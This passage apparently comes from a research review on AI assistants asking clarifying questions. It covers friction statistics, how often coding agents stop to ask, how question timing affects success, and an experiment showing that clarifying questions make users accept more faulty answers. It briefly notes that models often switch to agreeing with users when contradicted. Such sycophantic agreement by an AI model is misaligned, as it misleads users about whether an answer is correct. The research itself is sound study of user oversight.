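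Among the conversations with friction, the user caused it in 19.4%, nearly always by underspecifying the request. The model caused it in 38.6%, mainly because it could not do what the user wanted or stated something false. Both contributed in the remaining 42.0%, typically because the user left something out and the model then misread the request. Underspecified requests therefore played a part in up to 61% of these conversations, or about 30% of all conversations. A clarifying question might have helped in many of them, although the study did not test that.

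Users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Some repairs were followed by a productive outcome, meaning clarification, refinement or learning, more often than others:

| What the user did | Productive outcome |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Probed for a misunderstanding, for example by asking a question | 67.1% |
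| Made a direct repair of any kind | 61.8% |

Rewording a request tended to work less well than challenging the model's reasoning. But a user who can challenge the reasoning probably knows the subject and has found a specific fault, so the tactic may not work as well for others. An exchange can also look productive when the model has merely switched to agreeing with the user, as many models do when contradicted.

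A language model labelled the conversations, which the researchers never saw. They wrote the instructions for each label, and Anthropic ran them with Clio, its tool for analysing conversations privately, and returned only grouped results. To check the instructions, the researchers labelled ten public chats by hand for each type of label. The model agreed with them 56% of the time at first, and they revised the instructions until it agreed every time. Because they tuned the instructions on those chats, the 100% agreement doesn't show how accurate the labels are on new chats. The model could also miss a falsehood that the user missed, so the study probably undercounts false answers that users accepted.

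*Humans and AI Engage in Meaningful Collaborations*, an article from Stanford HAI, which supported the study, describes friction as a creative tension that drives learning. That is true of some friction, but the study's definition also includes hallucinations and failed attempts.

### How often coding agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The more experienced users also more often let it act without approving each step, so they seem to have partly replaced approval with interruption.

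The most common reasons why Claude Code stopped were:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

About half of the stops (35% plus 13%) concerned what the user wanted. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests that the agent sometimes went ahead when it should have asked for information. Claude itself sorted the reasons into these groups.

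Independent logs give a less favourable picture. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Developers interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and pushed back against the output in 45.7%. Both accounts can be right, because agents can ask twice as often as before and still ask rarely. Many of the objections were reports of failures, which a question about the user's wishes would not have prevented.

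### Questions that come too late

Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Counting the questions isn't enough to tell whether this happens, because the value of a user's reply depends on how much work the agent has already done.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly that value falls. The researchers removed one piece of information from each task, then supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally needs. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds in a test of tool use. "Goal" means the agent did not know exactly what to produce, and "input" means it did not know which data to use.

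| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

An agent that learned the goal after 10% of the work did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but learning it after 70% no longer helped. Learning about the input at 90% was worse than never learning about it, perhaps because the agent disrupted nearly finished work. Each figure comes from few tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

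In a further 300 sessions, models could ask clarifying questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, but their first questions came at similar points, on average 43% and 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time, although GPT-5.2 may have asked early in some sessions, since 43% is an average.

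Even a well-timed exchange depends on what the user says. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Zhou (2026) recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people worked with an agent on planning tasks such as assigning nurses. After an incorrect plan, 43% of the replies people gave left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a simulated user's replies. Tests with simulated users may therefore overstate how much an agent learns from real users.

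### What users think of questions

People often like being asked clarifying questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had ten people discuss their own health questions with two chatbots from Google. One answered at once, and the other asked questions for at least four turns first. Eight of the ten preferred the chatbot that asked questions first. One participant compared the experience to talking to a doctor, and felt more confident because the chatbot asked for more information before it answered.

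In a larger, blinded comparison, 130 people used a chatbot trained to ask questions and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They preferred the questioning chatbot for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it tailored its replies and understood their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use or on which chatbot they would choose next time. Unlike the ordinary version, the questioning chatbot showed its current best answer in a separate column, which may explain some of the preference. This layout was chosen because people in an earlier round had overlooked questions placed within or after long answers.

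Sayres and colleagues asked people how they felt about the conversations, not whether the answers were correct. Participants who felt more confident had reason to think the answer would be relevant, but not that it would be true.

### An experiment with two questions or none

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether clarifying questions change how people check a model's answer. They recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday decisions from a set of six: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Half got an answer straight away, while the other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences.

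Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could choose to install it themselves or pay someone to do it. The two questions covered the preferences in two of the three parts. The answer then had one paragraph for each part.

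Every participant saw one correct answer and two answers that each broke one requirement. For example, someone who had chosen to fit the lock themselves might read a plan that followed this preference but missed the deadline because the mounting bracket took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault by comparing the answer with them. They could then accept the answer unchanged or mark paragraphs and write what they wanted changed.

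| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Correct answers accepted | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty answers accepted | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Mean time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Answers for which participants opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Faulty answers whose fault participants reported | 38% | 30% | No |
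| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |

Participants who had answered clarifying questions also felt that the assistant understood them better. Of these participants, 81% agreed that being asked had made them trust the final answer more, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

The clarifying questions made participants more likely to accept both correct and faulty answers, but no worse at telling them apart. Participants accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without the questions, and 24 points more often with them.

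Participants who were asked clarifying questions had some good reason to accept answers more readily. The answers they received followed the preferences they had just stated, whereas people who got no questions received options picked at random. Requests for a different option because the participant preferred something else fell from 19% of answers to 11%. This could also lead people to accept more faulty answers even if they checked just as carefully, since fewer would reject a faulty answer simply because they disliked the option.

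The direct evidence that people checked less is mixed. They reported fewer faults, but the difference could be due to chance. They spent less time even on correct answers (53.3 seconds compared with 75.5), but they had already thought about some of the options, so they may just have read faster. Faster reading would not readily explain why they also felt less need to double-check.

### Faults near the questions

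The strongest evidence comes from comparing faults in the parts that the assistant had asked about with faults in the part it had not.

| Measure | No questions | Fault in a part asked about | Fault in the part not asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Faulty paragraphs that participants left unmarked | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Faults that participants reported | 38% | 23% | 37% |

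The last two columns differ significantly in every row. The faults themselves can't explain the difference, because each of the 18 faults appeared equally often in the part the assistant had asked about and the part it hadn't. When the fault was in the part not asked about, the figures were close to those of people who got no questions. The extra acceptance of faulty answers was thus mostly confined to the topics the assistant had raised. Yet the assistant had asked only about preferences, such as who should fit a lock, and asking about these is no evidence that its factual claims, such as when the parts will arrive, are correct.

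Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is grounding, the linguistic term for how people in conversation ask and answer questions until they are satisfied that they understand each other. Once the assistant has asked about the installation and taken the reply into account, the installation may feel settled. The second is personalisation. A paragraph that follows a choice the reader has just made may look carefully considered, so the reader skims it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the same paragraphs had both features. Testing an assistant that asked questions but ignored the replies would show how much of the effect comes from asking alone.

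A chatbot's manner can have a similar effect even when it asks no questions. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot, specifically when its information was wrong.

People also did not always act on the faults they noticed. When Zheng and colleagues explained the faults at the end and asked who had noticed them, participants said they had noticed 162 of 360. In 24% of those cases, they had left the faulty paragraph unmarked. When they had only suspected a problem, they left the paragraph unmarked 90% of the time, about as often as when they had noticed nothing (92%). These reports rely on memory, and some participants may have claimed to have noticed faults that they only learned about from the explanation.

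### A better answer and a weaker check

A clarifying question can improve an answer but also make the user less likely to notice its remaining errors. The usual rule for deciding when to ask weighs the improvement in the answer against the user's time and leaves out this risk.

If people accept 39% of faulty answers without clarifying questions and 52% with them, questions reduce the number of faulty answers people accept only if they cut the number produced by more than about a quarter (0.39/0.52 = 0.75). Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are faulty without questions, and people accept about 8 of them. With questions, people would still accept about 8 if 15 answers were faulty, but only about 5 if 10 were.

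A cut of that size is possible but not guaranteed. When Zhang and Choi gave GPT-3 clarified versions of ambiguous questions, its wrong answers fell by 21% to 23%, slightly less than the cut needed here. That model is old and the task was different, so this is only an illustration. If we count unmarked faulty paragraphs instead of accepted answers, the cut needed is about 14%, but the difference between the experiment's two groups was not significant on that measure. The researchers fixed the number of faults in advance, so asking questions could not prevent any mistakes. The experiment therefore measured the downside of asking and can't show whether asking helps overall.

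Other features of the experiment make its percentages a poor guide to everyday use. Two-thirds of the answers were faulty, probably a far higher share than most users encounter. Participants didn't have to live in the apartment or pay for the car, and people may check more carefully when they do. In the Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues studied, users took the output without changes in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those with high stakes.

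On the other hand, the faults were fairly easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error, so the main experiment left factual errors out. People may already check so little for ordinary hallucinations that clarifying questions can't reduce their checking much further.

### Keeping users alert

Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should show which requirements it has checked and which parts of its answer rest on assumptions. Simply marking a topic as covered could strengthen users' impression that nothing is left to check.

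They also propose that the assistant should check more carefully wherever it has asked a question, since users are least likely to find a fault there. This would combine clarifying questions with self-reflection, which suits the task because the check has a definite answer. For example, a two-week delivery misses a one-week deadline. It would be sensible to run the check in a fresh prompt containing only the plan and the requirements.

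Another option is to ask the user a question after the answer as well, such as whether the delivery date fits the deadline. The researchers cite earlier work which found that prompts to stop and think can reduce overreliance, but that people rate them less favourably, so a developer who judged such a prompt by user satisfaction alone might remove it. The researchers have not tested any of these designs, and they recommend using them only where more checking is valuable, because each extra prompt takes effort.
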